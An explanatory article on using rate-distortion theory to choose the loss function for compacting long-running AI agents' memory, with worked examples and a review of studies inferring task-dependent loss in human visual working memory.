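# Rate-Distortion Theory and the Choice of Loss Function in Lossy Agent Memory

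## Lossy compression and how AI agents shorten their memory

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that covers lossy compression, which shortens data so much that nobody can recover the original exactly. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, set it out in 1959. The theory gives the smallest number of bits needed for a given acceptable error. Lossy compression is the basis of the JPEG standard for pictures and the MPEG standards for video, as *Third-Order Asymptotics for Fixed-Length Lossy Compression of Discrete Memoryless Sources* (2026) notes.

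AI agents have given rate-distortion theory a new use. An agent that works on one task for hours or days builds up a record longer than its underlying model can read. The record has to be shortened, which loses information, and the quality of the shortened version depends on how much each loss matters. A rule that assigns a number to how bad a loss is is called a distortion measure in information theory and usually a loss function in machine learning. Nobody has yet settled which loss function suits an agent's memory.

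### Why the history outgrows the model

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to run a test or open a file. The program carries out the action through a tool and adds the result to a record of the task, then the model reads the updated record and writes the next action. The model retains nothing about the task between calls, so it can use information from step 12 at step 300 only if that information is in the text it receives at step 300.

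That text has a size limit, the context window. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and likens it to a working memory. The window is measured in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Some Claude models take up to a million tokens and others 200,000. Every turn stays in the record in full, so the record only grows. A long log file can add 5,000 tokens, and an agent that adds that many at every step fills a million-token window in 200 steps. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of memory methods for language models, observe that an agent's record of tool calls soon outgrows any context window.

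Current Claude models stop generating when they reach the limit of their context window. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect developers call context rot. Text that fits may therefore still hurt performance, which is a reason to shorten the context well before the limit.

The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version so that the work can continue. The compactor is whatever makes the replacement, such as a prompt, a model, a trained policy or a fixed rule. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes one such mechanism, a beta feature from January 2026. The company's server counts the input tokens in each request. Once the count passes a trigger (150,000 tokens by default, with a minimum of 50,000), Claude writes a summary of the conversation. The server puts the summary in a marked block, and the model continues from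 there. On later requests, the server drops everything before the block. At the default trigger, a 3,000-token summary would replace a record fifty times as long.

The default prompt for that summary includes a warning that the raw history may no longer be accessible, followed by an instruction to "Write down anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings". A developer can replace this prompt, for instance to request code snippets and variable names.

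Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now directs developers to a newer version, compaction on demand, in which the developer's program decides when to ask for a summary. The last few turns can stay word for word while the summary covers the older ones, and a conversation that already opens with a summary can be compacted again. The overview recommends writing a custom prompt "when the default summary drops something a later turn needs".

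OpenAI also compacts at a threshold or on request, but the compacted item is encrypted and not meant for people to read. *Compaction*, a page on the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, puts the default trigger at 90% of the context window and describes a warning that prompts the agent to save material to a separate memory first. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* recommends using a smaller model to write the summary than the one that does the work.

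### Rate, distortion and the function that joins them

Lossless compression, as in a zip file, preserves the original exactly, but it cannot compress data below the entropy of the source, which is the average uncertainty about what the source will produce. Entropy is one bit for a fair coin flip and close to zero for a coin that nearly always lands heads. Compressing data below its entropy introduces errors.

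*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2023) defines the basic terms of lossy compression for machine learning readers. A source produces data X with certain probabilities. An encoder turns X into a description, and a decoder turns the description into a reconstruction, X̂. The rate is the average length of the description in bits. The distortion measure d(x, x̂) is a non-negative number that says how bad it is to reconstruct x as x̂, and the expected distortion E[d(X, X̂)] is its average. A JPEG encoder, for example, cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into a set of coefficients and rounds these to whole numbers, which discards information. It then packs the rounded numbers into bits without further loss.

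The theory also needs a measure of how much X̂ reveals about X. This measure is the mutual information, I(X;X̂), which is the uncertainty about X before seeing X̂ minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. It is zero if X̂ is independent of X, and it equals the entropy of X if X̂ determines X completely. Mutual information doesn't measure how good the reconstruction is. Only the distortion function d accounts for how bad the errors are. For example, a decoder that swaps heads and tails gets every flip of a fair coin wrong, but the mutual information is still one bit per flip because anyone who knew about the swap could undo it.

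The rate-distortion function combines the two:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂) subject to E[d(X,X̂)] ≤ D

The minimum is taken over all rules, including random ones, for producing X̂ from X with an average distortion of at most D. R(D) is the number of bits of information X̂ carries about X under the rule that preserves the least. Shannon proved that no code can keep the distortion within D at a lower rate, and that codes that compress long stretches of data together can get arbitrarily close to R(D). Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) survey models of human and machine decision-making under limited capacity in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, and interpret R(D) as the fewest bits about X that one must retain, on average, to keep the loss of fidelity within D.

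An agent usually starts with a fixed memory budget and has to minimize distortion within it. The inverse function, D(R), gives the lowest expected distortion possible when the mutual information is at most R bits. Both curves are decreasing and convex, so each additional bit reduces distortion by less than the one before.

A third version fixes neither the rate R nor the distortion D. It minimizes D + βR, where β is the amount of distortion worth accepting to save one bit. A small β leads to a long, accurate memory and a large β to a short, crude one, and trying every β traces out the curve. (Yang and colleagues weight the distortion instead of the rate, which is equivalent.) The curve for a limited family of practical codes can be non-convex, and then no value of β reaches the points above its lower convex hull. This version suits context rot rather well, because there every token does some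 harm even when the window has room.

### Coin flips at half a bit each

Take a fair coin, flip it many times, and count every wrongly remembered flip as one error, whichever way it goes. D is then the fraction of flips that the decoder gets wrong. For this case MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation*, a set of lecture notes, gives a formula that holds for D up to one half:

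R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

Here h(D) is the entropy of a biased coin that lands heads with probability D. A fair flip starts with one bit of uncertainty. Once the decoder's guess is known, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the guess is wrong. The probability of that is at most D, so at most h(D) bits of uncertainty remain, and the guess must have supplied at least 1 − h(D) bits. The bound is tight if errors occur with probability D, independently of the guess, because exactly h(D) bits of uncertainty then remain.

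The rate is one bit per flip when D is zero and falls to zero when D is one half, because blind guessing already achieves that error rate. At D = 0.11, h(D) is almost exactly 0.5, so half a bit per flip is enough to keep the error rate to about 11%. The first half-bit therefore cuts the error rate from 50% to 11%, and the second removes the remaining 11 points. If the goal is to minimize D plus β times the rate, half a bit is the best choice when β is about 0.33. If saving a bit is worth a whole error (β = 1), the best choice is to keep about 0.08 bits per flip and get one flip in three wrong.

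Storing the first 50 of 100 flips and guessing the rest takes 50 bits and produces 25 errors on average, more than twice the theoretical minimum. A better code allows errors in any position. The encoder and decoder agree beforehand on a codebook of 2⁵⁰ strings, each 100 flips long. The encoder finds the string nearest to the actual flips and sends its number, which takes 50 bits, and the decoder looks the number up. About 2⁵⁰ sequences lie within a dozen errors of any given string, so 2⁵⁰ well-spread strings are roughly enough to cover all 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. With longer strings and the same half bit per flip, the error rate approaches 11%.

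### How well the theory fits an agent

Rate-distortion theory applies fairly directly to agent memory. X is the history, the compactor is the encoder, the summary is the description, and the model that continues working from the summary is the decoder. Colaco and Lahjouji set up the problem in nearly the same way. One operator maps the history to a compact memory within a budget, a second runs the model on that memory instead of the original history, and the distortion is the expected loss on the task.

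The encoder and decoder also share something like a codebook, because both have a prior, or knowledge of which histories are likely. A language model gets this prior from its training. A summary can therefore leave out whatever its reader would fill in correctly, such as what a unit test is. In Anthropic's mechanism, the same model writes and reads the summary. When a small model writes for a larger one, as Docker recommends, their priors may differ, and the small model could leave out something that the large one fills in wrongly.

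An agent's decoder outputs the next action rather than a reconstruction of the history, so there is no X̂ to compare with the original X. Distortion can still be defined without X̂. Arumugam and colleagues measure it directly between the original and its compressed version, while Colaco and Lahjouji score the output that the model produces from the compact memory.

The theory's units fit agent memory less well. Colaco and Lahjouji measure rate in bytes for a model's internal cache, in tokens for a prompt, and by the size of the store for an agent. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, and in ordinary prose it carries far less because much of the text is predictable. A token budget therefore limits the information in a summary but doesn't measure it, and two summaries of equal length can carry very different amounts. The lower bound still holds when rate is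 measured in tokens. If R(D) for some kind of history were 33,000 bits, any token limit below about 2,000 would be too low to keep the expected distortion within D.

Shannon's limit applies to long runs of independent draws from one source, whereas an agent has a single history in which each step depends on the steps before. Even for coin flips, no code reaches the limit at any finite length. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, shows that the extra rate needed above the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n flips. For an exactly fair coin, that term vanishes and the correction is smaller. Kostina and Verdú (2011), in *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime*, had already derived the same rate of decline for memoryless sources in general. An agent's steps are not memoryless, so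 neither result applies to them directly.

One can, however, treat the whole history as a single draw from all the histories that such an agent might have had. Dependence between steps is then not a problem, and coding only one draw adds very few bits. *Discrete Layered Entropy, Conditional Compression and a Tighter Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, a 2025 paper on coding single draws, proves that one draw can be coded in at most R(D) + log₂(R(D) + 3.4) + 3 bits on average. When R(D) is 33,000 bits, the extra terms add 18 bits, or about one token.

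I'd be wary of reading too much into this.

The average is taken over all the histories the agent might have had, so it guarantees nothing about the one it did have. The proof also doesn't provide a practical code. Yang and colleagues note that codebook methods quickly become intractable for high-dimensional data, and that R(D) has no known formula outside a few simple cases. R(D) is a lower bound on the rate, but nobody has measured it for an agent.

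These results hold for any distortion measure. Yang and colleagues note that R(D) depends only on the distribution of the data and the choice of d. The distribution of histories depends on the agent and its work, and a developer could try to estimate it from logs. The distortion measure has to be chosen by someone, and that choice determines which errors the best code will make. The coin example counted a lost head and a lost tail equally because the problem specified it. If the measure counted only misspelled words, the same mathematics would give the memory that best preserves spelling.

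## The distortion measure: how a compressor ranks its errors

The distortion measure is a function d: 𝒳 × 𝒳̂ → [0, ∞), where 𝒳 is the set of things that might have happened and 𝒳̂ is the set of things the memory might return. Shannon introduced the idea in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, eleven years before his full treatment of lossy compression. He showed that, for long messages and under mild conditions, any reasonable way of judging a communication system amounts to averaging such a function over pairs of sent and received messages. His examples include squared error and squared error with a different weight for each frequency. For speech, he suggested the fraction of words that a listener misinterprets. He had no formula for this fraction but thought that enough experiments on hearing could determine it.

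The two sets need not contain the same kind of thing. In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) study an agent that explores an unknown environment. There x is the environment, x̂ is a target action, and d is the squared difference in reward between the best action and x̂. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to write their own summaries, compares a full history with its summary. For each token of the agent's later actions, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities the model assigns given the summary and those it would assign given the full history. This divergence is zero when the probabilities agree. The distortion is the expected sum of these divergences up to the next compaction or the end of the task.

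Shannon described d as a kind of distance, but unlike an ordinary distance, it need not be symmetric. An agent that remembers "don't delete the table" as "delete the table" may destroy a database, whereas the opposite mistake may only lead to a question to the user. The distortion of a combined error can also exceed the sum of the distortions of its parts. Under squared error, two successive errors of 1 have a total distortion of 2, while the combined error of 2 has a distortion of 4. An agent that compacts its memory twice can therefore end up with more distortion than the two compactions would suggest when measured separately.

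*Optimal forgetting* (Nagy, Török and Orbán, 2020), which treats human memory as lossy compression, points out that a distortion measure ranks errors. The best code first discards the information whose loss adds the least distortion. But the ranking alone doesn't determine the code, because the theory averages the penalties, so their sizes matter too. Absolute and squared error rank single errors the same way, but one error of 3 adds as much distortion as three errors of 1 under absolute error, and three times as much under squared error. At a fixed budget, multiplying every penalty by ten leaves the best code unchanged, and so does adding a penalty that depends only on x, since no choice of x̂ can avoid it.

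### Rate, prior, decoder and proxy

A summary may omit something because the distortion measure gave little weight to losing it, because the budget was too small, or because the compactor relied on the reader to guess it. The omission alone doesn't show which. *Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021), a review of how people decide with limited mental capacity, separates the prior, the encoder, the decoder and the objective for this sort of reason. Modellers usually assume some of these parts and infer the others.

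The rate does not affect which errors are worse. Raising β in D + βR shortens the memory but does not change the distortion measure d.

The prior is easier to mistake for the distortion measure, because both affect what the memory keeps. Bhui and colleagues describe a representation with a limited number of internal states that carries as much information as possible about a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution. It separates values more finely near the middle than at the extremes because values fall near the middle more often, not because anyone specified that the middle matters more.

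The formula for the best code shows both influences. At the optimum, the probability of reconstructing x as x̂ is proportional to

q(x̂) · 2^(−d(x, x̂)/β)

Here q(x̂) is how often the code produces x̂ overall, and β is again the distortion worth accepting to save one bit. If one reconstruction is eight times as common as another, its distortion can be 3β higher and the code will still choose it equally often. So when β is large, the memory favours common reconstructions. An agent that nearly always works on Python projects could come to remember a rare Ruby project as Python, even if that error is serious. The separation isn't perfect, since q itself depends on the prior and on d. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Arumugam and Van Roy run inside their agent, finds the optimum by updating q and the code in turn.

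The decoder fills in what the memory leaves out, so it affects which errors occur. The distortion measure d then determines how much each error counts, so the best way to fill a gap depends on d. If the memory stores nothing about a number, the best guess is its mean under squared error, its median under absolute error, and its most likely value if all wrong answers count equally.

Colaco and Lahjouji point out that no method can compute the distortion, meaning the expected loss on a later answer, at the time of compaction, because the answer doesn't exist yet. Methods instead measure a proxy, such as attention scores or a model's own judgement of salience. A proxy that works well for one purpose can be a poor guide for another. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model pick the sentences it judged necessary for the current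 question in a reading-comprehension dataset. With a quarter of the tokens, this raised the model's accuracy on that question by 11.4 points. Across their experiments, though, scores on the current question did not reliably show how well a compacted text served later questions.

### One bit for two features

A small example makes the effect of d exact. A memory has to hold two independent numbers, each from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The distortion measure is weighted squared error:

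d(x, x̂) = w₁(x₁ − x̂₁)² + w₂(x₂ − x̂₂)²

The budget is one bit for the pair, and the problem is how to divide it.

The lowest mean squared error that R bits can achieve for a single Gaussian feature of variance σ² is σ²·2^(−2R), so each additional bit divides the minimum error by four. The argument is the same as for the coin flips. The uncertainty is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits at the start and at most ½ log₂(2πeD) bits once the error has variance D, so the memory must supply at least ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits. Setting this minimum equal to R and solving for D gives the formula.

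With two independent features, what the memory holds about one is no help with the other, so the bits add up and the task is to minimize

w₁σ₁²·2^(−2R₁) + w₂σ₂²·2^(−2R₂) subject to R₁ + R₂ = R

A little extra rate for a feature reduces its weighted error in proportion to the weighted error that remains (by 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, times that amount per bit). The next sliver of the budget should therefore always go to the feature with the larger remaining weighted error. Once the two are level, they share whatever is left. Calling that common level θ gives the allocation rule:

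R_i = max(0, ½ log₂(w_i σ_i²/θ))

A feature whose weighted variance starts below θ gets no bits. The threshold θ is the value that makes the rates add up to the budget. Engineers call this reverse water-filling, with θ as the water level.

With equal weights, each feature gets ½ log₂(1/θ) bits, for a total of log₂(1/θ). The total is one bit when θ = ½, so each feature gets half a bit and has an error of 0.5.

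With weights of 4 and 1, the total if both features received bits would be ½ log₂(4/θ) + ½ log₂(1/θ), or ½ log₂(4/θ²). Setting this equal to one bit gives θ = 1. The first feature gets ½ log₂ 4, which is the whole bit, and the second gets ½ log₂ 1, which is zero. The errors are 0.25 and 1. An error of 1 is the full variance of the second feature, so the memory contains nothing about it and the decoder outputs its mean.

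With two bits and the same weights, θ falls to ½, and the split is 1.5 bits and 0.5.

| Weights | Total bits | Bits for feature 1 | Bits for feature 2 | Error in feature 1 | Error in feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 4 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |

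Even a fairly modest preference, such as weights of 4 and 1, leaves the second feature with no bits when the budget is one bit. The heavier feature gets the first ½ log₂(w₁/w₂) bits, which is one bit here, and the two features split any remaining bits equally. At ten bits, both errors are tiny and the weights hardly matter, so the choice of loss function matters most when the memory is small.

Each code has 25% more total distortion than the other under the measure it was not optimized for. Under equal weights, the even split has a total distortion of 1 and the one-sided split has 1.25. Under weights of 4 and 1, the even split has 2.5 and the one-sided split has 2.

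The same thing happens with more features. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) notes that at low rates the best code sends no information about some of the lowest-variance features, which can be a problem if those features matter to somebody. *On the Rate Distortion Function of Certain Sources* recounts that the engineer David Sakrison proposed a weighted squared error to protect fine details of a signal that plain squared error would lose.

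The allocation rule depends on weight and variance only through their product, w_iσ_i², so a feature with weight 4 and variance 1 gets as many bits as one with weight 1 and variance 4. It is therefore impossible to tell from a feature's bit count alone whether the feature is important or merely hard to predict. *WaterSIC* (2026), a paper on compressing language model parameters, uses the product form to turn a weighted problem into an unweighted one by rescaling each component.

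Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, derive the rule for any number of features, also for compressing a model's parameters. They weight an error in a parameter by the average square of the input that the parameter multiplies, because that determines how far the error disturbs the output. If only the encoder has the weights, and it picks the best entry from a general-purpose codebook, the loss compared with the ideal code is never more than 0.11 bits per component. For the one-bit example with weights 4 and 1, their formula gives a distortion of about 2.14, against 2 for the ideal code and 2.5 for the even split. For an agent, this would suggest that whatever writes the summary needs information about what matters, and that the model reading it can work largely without that information, though nobody has proved a similar result for text.

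These figures are limits for coding many such pairs together. A single Gaussian number stored in one bit has an error of at least about 0.36, rather than 0.25, and a single number can't be stored on its own in half a bit.

### One transcript, four measures

Four distortion measures are the main candidates for an agent's history, which doesn't consist of Gaussian features with given weights. Under verbatim fidelity, every departure from the original wording or data counts as distortion. Under gist fidelity, distortion depends on how far the meaning has changed, according to a model of the world. Decision loss, as *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) defines it, is the value of the best action given the full history minus the value of the action the agent takes based on its memory. Under goal preservation, distortion is the loss or alteration of the instructions, aims and limits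 that bind later action. Engineers who study communication between machines make similar distinctions. In *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025) distinguish accurate transmission of a message from transmission of its meaning and from success at the task.

Suppose an agent is sorting out a small company's supplier accounts. At the start, the user told it not to email the supplier without approval, an instruction that took 15 tokens. The number of an unpaid invoice, 20817-C, appeared once and took 10 tokens. The user's messages have become shorter and more irritated since the agent's second mistake. An import script failed with the same error on 80 consecutive rows, filling 4,000 tokens of log, until the agent swapped the day and month in the dates. The next step is to enter the invoice in the payment system, and the summary can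 be at most 30 tokens long.

The table shows what would plausibly happen to each item. It is an illustration, and no compactor produced it.

| Item | Verbatim fidelity | Gist fidelity | Decision loss | Goal preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | Disappears | Becomes "an unpaid invoice" | Survives | Survives if it is part of the stated aim |
| Mood of the conversation | Disappears | Survives | Disappears | Disappears |
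| Prohibition on emailing | Disappears | Blurs into "the user is cautious" | Survives if the agent might otherwise email | Survives word for word |
| Debugging log | Survives almost whole | Becomes "an import problem, now fixed" | Survives as the date fix if the import will run again | Disappears |

It may be surprising that the verbatim column does not put the invoice number first. The measure counts every wrong token equally, and the log makes up nearly all the tokens. One copy of the error line, plus a note that it repeats for 80 rows, restores almost 4,000 tokens. Losing the prohibition adds 15 errors, less than half a percent of the record. If an error in an identifier counted a thousand times as much as an error in a log line, the invoice number would come first. This weighting works as it did in the Gaussian example, but applies to tokens instead of features.

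If decision loss is an average, the prohibition's survival depends on how likely the agent is to consider emailing the supplier. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) also treats a history as a set of separate items, such as error messages and instructions, but assumes that an adversary chooses what the agent will need, so the worst case matters instead of the average. What should be kept depends just as much on the agent's next step. If the agent had to answer a complaint from the user instead of paying the invoice, keeping the user's mood would reduce decision loss more than keeping the invoice number.

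## Task-dependent loss in human perception and working memory

Human memory loses information under a tight limit, as a lossy compressor does, but no engineer chose its distortion measure. Psychologists have therefore tried to infer the measure from people's mistakes and to find out whether it changes with the task. Most of their experiments concern visual working memory, which holds what a person has just seen for seconds or minutes. Its capacity is small enough to make errors common. Sims, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Cost Function in Color Perception and Memory*, put it at about two to four bits for a simple feature such as colour or orientation.

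This research grew out of the efficient-coding hypothesis, proposed by the neuroscientist Horace Barlow in 1961, that sensory systems adapt to the statistics of the signals they receive. A neuron that used half its range of firing rates for light levels that hardly ever occur would waste that half. The hypothesis accounts for how often each signal occurs (the prior) but not for the loss that errors cause. Sims (2016), in *Rate-distortion theory and human perception*, starts from the premise that perception exists to help people achieve their goals, and concludes that a perceptual system with limited capacity should minimize the loss from its errors.

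The resulting model treats visual working memory as a channel that carries a signal through time. A person sees x and remembers x̂, and the probabilities p(x̂|x) define the channel. The best channel minimizes the expected distortion, measured by a cost function L(x, x̂), within a capacity of C bits. Predicting someone's errors therefore requires a prior, a capacity and a cost function.

### Wider spread and more items

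Sims, Jacobs and Knill (2012), in *An Ideal Observer Analysis of Visual Working Memory*, derived what such a channel does when features vary more or when there are more of them to remember. Suppose the angles of some arrows follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σ², and memory adds Gaussian noise of variance σₑ². The noisy trace then carries ½ log₂(1 + σ²/σₑ²) bits about an arrow. Setting this equal to R and solving for the noise gives

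σₑ² = σ²/(2^(2R) − 1)

The noise grows with the spread of the arrows because the same number of bits has to cover a wider range. This version leaves out the noise from the eye that the full model includes. The best estimate is a weighted average of the trace, with weight 1 − 2^(−2R), and the average angle, with weight 2^(−2R). Its mean squared error is σ²·2^(−2R), which is the Gaussian limit.

If memory divides R bits equally among n items, each item gets R/n bits and the error becomes σ²·2^(−2R/n). The table lists this error for a total of four bits.

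| Arrows | Bits per arrow | Typical error, spread of 15° | Typical error, spread of 60° | Weight on the average angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.9° | 3.8° | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.8° | 15° | 6% |
| 4 | 1 | 7.5° | 30° | 25% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 10.6° | 42.4° | 50% |

So memory should get worse with more items and with a wider spread, and answers should lean further towards the average as items are added. Conventional Bayesian models instead assume that the amount of noise stays the same whatever the spread. The mean squared error could then never exceed the variance of the noise, and accuracy would decline only slowly as the arrows became more varied.

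Sims, Jacobs and Knill tested this on 28 volunteers, 14 in each of two experiments. In one experiment, a screen showed one, two, four or eight coloured arrows for half a second, then went blank for half a second. One arrow then reappeared, rotated by between 2.5 and 40 degrees, and the volunteer said which way it had turned. The arrows' original angles had a standard deviation of 15 degrees on two of the four days and 60 degrees on the other two. The other experiment used the same design with line lengths instead of angles. Each volunteer completed 3,584 trials.

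Accuracy fell with more arrows and with a wider spread of angles, and the wider spread did more harm when there were more arrows. Accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower under the wide spread with one arrow and 7.4 points lower with two. Because unusual angles might just be harder to see, the researchers also looked only at wide-spread trials whose angles matched those in the narrow condition. Accuracy on those trials was still lower. Answers also leaned towards the average, more strongly when there were more arrows.

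Models that split memory equally among all items fit less well. The best-fitting models let the number of stored items vary from trial to trial, so that a person sometimes remembers many items vaguely and sometimes a few precisely. These comparisons do not test the cost function, because the analysis assumed squared error throughout.

### Sorting plants by their leaves

In *Adaptive allocation of human visual working memory capacity*, Bates, Lerch and colleagues (2019) varied the prior in one experiment and the penalty for errors in another. Both experiments used computer-generated pictures of a plant.

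The first experiment had 324 participants, 81 in each of four groups. On each of 220 trials, a participant saw a plant for two seconds, a blank screen for one second and then a second plant, and said whether the two plants were the same. On half the trials the leaf width had changed, by 8% or 16% of its full range. For one group, all widths on a scale from 0 to 100 were equally likely. For the other three groups, widths clustered around 30, 50 and 75 respectively, with a standard deviation of 10.

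The same capacity can represent a narrow range more precisely, so the clustered groups should do better. Those groups got 84%, 81% and 78% of trials right. Some widths might be easier to compare than others, so Bates and colleagues selected trials from the uniform group that matched the clustered groups' mix of widths. The uniform group's accuracy on those trials was 75%, 71% and 73%. The groups performed equally well at the start, and their accuracy diverged early in training, as expected if they were learning the distribution.

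The fitted capacity was 2.26 bits. The model also estimated what each clustered group had learned. The inferred means were about 31, 49 and 59, the last well below the true value of 75, and the inferred standard deviations were about 20, twice the true value. People had quickly learned roughly what to expect.

In the second experiment, all participants saw much the same plants, but the feature that mattered differed between two groups. The 101 participants learned to sort plants into two invented subspecies. For 50 of them, leaf width determined the subspecies and leaf angle was irrelevant. For the other 51, the reverse was true. After 64 sorting trials, they did 44 more sorting trials and 44 memory tests, mixed in random order. In the memory tests, either or both features could change, and participants got no feedback.

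Training made people relatively more sensitive to the feature they had sorted by. A statistical model fitted the answers better when it let sensitivity to each feature depend on the training (p = 0.009).

Bates and colleagues then fitted the channel model again, this time estimating the cost function. A free cost function for 121 plants would need 14,520 parameters. They cut these to 20 by treating costs as distances on a flat map and estimating only the ten gaps between neighbouring widths and the ten between neighbouring angles. The estimated capacities were nearly equal, at 4.16 bits for the group trained on angle and 4.06 for the group trained on width, but the costs differed. After angle training, distances along the angle dimension were about 1.25 times those along the width dimension, while after width training the two were nearly equal. Leaf angle may be easier to see, or it may mean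 more to people because drooping leaves are a bad sign in a house plant. If so, training on width only offset an advantage that angle already had.

This is better evidence for a task-dependent loss than the first experiment, because the prior and the capacity barely differed between the groups. But the effect is fairly small. If loss grew with the square of distance, a factor of 1.25 would mean a weight of about 1.56, and the Gaussian allocation rule would give leaf angle a third of a bit more than leaf width, out of about four bits. Fits to individual participants showed the same shift, but the evidence was only just convincing (p = 0.034). Participants may have learned to attend to one feature and ignore the other. Bates and colleagues agree that attention could be involved, but see it as a means of reallocation rather than a rival explanation.

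An item can also matter more because it is more likely to be needed. In *Strategic allocation of working memory resource*, Yoo, Klyszejko and colleagues (2018) asked people to remember the locations of four targets that had different probabilities of being tested. People remembered the likelier targets more accurately, but they gave those targets less memory than would be proportional to their probabilities, and gave the unlikely ones more. The best policy is not proportional either, since under the Gaussian rule a target four times as likely to be tested should get one extra bit, not four times as many. Yoo and colleagues found that a model that minimizes expected error explained their results well.

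### From errors back to the loss

Estimating a cost function from behaviour in this way is called inverse decision theory, because ordinary decision theory works out the best behaviour from a given cost function. The inverse method assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and works out which cost function would make it so. Sims (2015), in *The cost of misremembering*, applied it to delayed recall, in which people see something and reproduce it from memory after a short pause.

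The formula for the best code makes the inversion possible. Taking its logarithm and solving for the cost gives

L(x, x̂) = β log₂[q(x̂)/p(x̂|x)] + a(x)

where q(x̂) is again how often x̂ is the answer overall, and a(x) depends only on what the person saw. Suppose all answers are equally common overall. An error that people make half as often as they give the right answer then costs β more than the right answer, and one that they make a quarter as often costs 2β more. The errors people avoid most are the expensive ones. At a fixed capacity, neither a(x) nor the scale of L affects the best code, so behaviour cannot reveal either.

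With hundreds of possible stimuli and answers, many errors occur too seldom for anyone to estimate their probabilities directly. Researchers therefore propose a simple form for the cost and adjust it to fit. The colour study by Sims, Ma and colleagues went as follows:

1. They took data from earlier experiments in which people picked a matching colour from a wheel of 180 hues, either with the original in view or from memory.
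2. They proposed a cost with two terms. One was the distance around the wheel, ½[1 − cos(x̂ − x)], and the other was the probability that the two hues would get different colour names. A separate task, in which people chose the best example of each colour, supplied the location and width of each colour category.
3. For a given capacity and a given strength of each category, they computed the best possible channel with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.
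4. They calculated how probable people's actual answers would be under that channel, and adjusted the capacity and the strengths to make the answers as probable as possible.
5. They repeated the fit with other cost functions and compared the results, with a penalty for extra parameters.

Capacity was estimated at 3.02 bits with the colour in view and 2.60 bits from memory, while the two loss functions were very similar. The delay therefore seems to have changed the rate much more than the loss. A loss function combining distance and colour names fitted far better than one using either alone. The category purple affected answers when the colour was in view but not from memory, which remains unexplained. The fits pooled all participants' answers, which would hide individual differences.

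Sims (2015) found that a memory model with an inferred loss function explained several delayed-recall datasets better than alternative models did. Many existing models assume that memory only adds noise to visual input. Van den Berg and Ma (2018), in *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory*, describe Sims's loss as a two-parameter function that can level off, so that a huge error is penalized hardly more than a large one. Sims also compared people's errors with those of a memory model designed for the natural task of correcting one's gaze after an eye movement misses its target. A loss that levels off would make some sense for this task, because a gaze that lands on the wrong object has missed its target however far away that object is.

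An error in recall does not necessarily mean that the stored memory is wrong. *Categorical judgments do not modify sensory representations in working memory* reports two experiments in which people judged which category the average orientation of an image belonged to, learned whether they were right, and then recalled the orientation. When the feedback corrected them, they could combine the original sensory information with the new category. The researchers found no lasting effect of the wrong judgement on the memory. A bias towards a category can therefore arise in the decoder, after storage, so a cost function inferred from people's answers reflects both the encoder and the decoder.

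### Generalization, neurons and similar pictures

Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that the tendency to treat one stimulus like another falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derived this law from the same formula. Shepard's measure of the tendency multiplies the two probabilities of confusing x and x̂, divides by the two probabilities of identifying each correctly, and takes the square root. The frequencies q cancel. If the loss is symmetric and is zero for correct answers, the measure equals 2^(−L(x, x̂)/β), which falls exponentially as the loss from confusion grows, and psychological distance is one possible choice of L. Sims found the predicted curve in nine sets of experiments, on stimuli including taste, loudness, colour and musical timbre.

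*Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory* (Jakob and Gershman, 2023) shows how a group of neurons could carry out the optimization. Each neuron in the model has a preferred stimulus, and each of its spikes counts as a momentary vote for that stimulus. How often a neuron fires relative to the others depends on the loss that would result from answering with its preferred stimulus, and on how often it tends to fire overall, which plays the role of q. A shared gain goes up or down to keep the information rate at capacity. When there are more items to remember, the gain is lower and each memory is less precise.

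They fitted the model to one experiment and then tested it on others without changing any parameters. They also reanalysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and found that variations in performance tracked changes in neural gain, as the model predicts. The model assumes its distortion function (a cosine of the angular error), so it shows how neurons might minimize a loss but doesn't identify the loss. Most models of this kind start from ready-made features such as orientation or colour, whereas the neural network in Bates and Jacobs (2020) starts from pixels and learns to compress them for the task that follows, such as classification or recognition.

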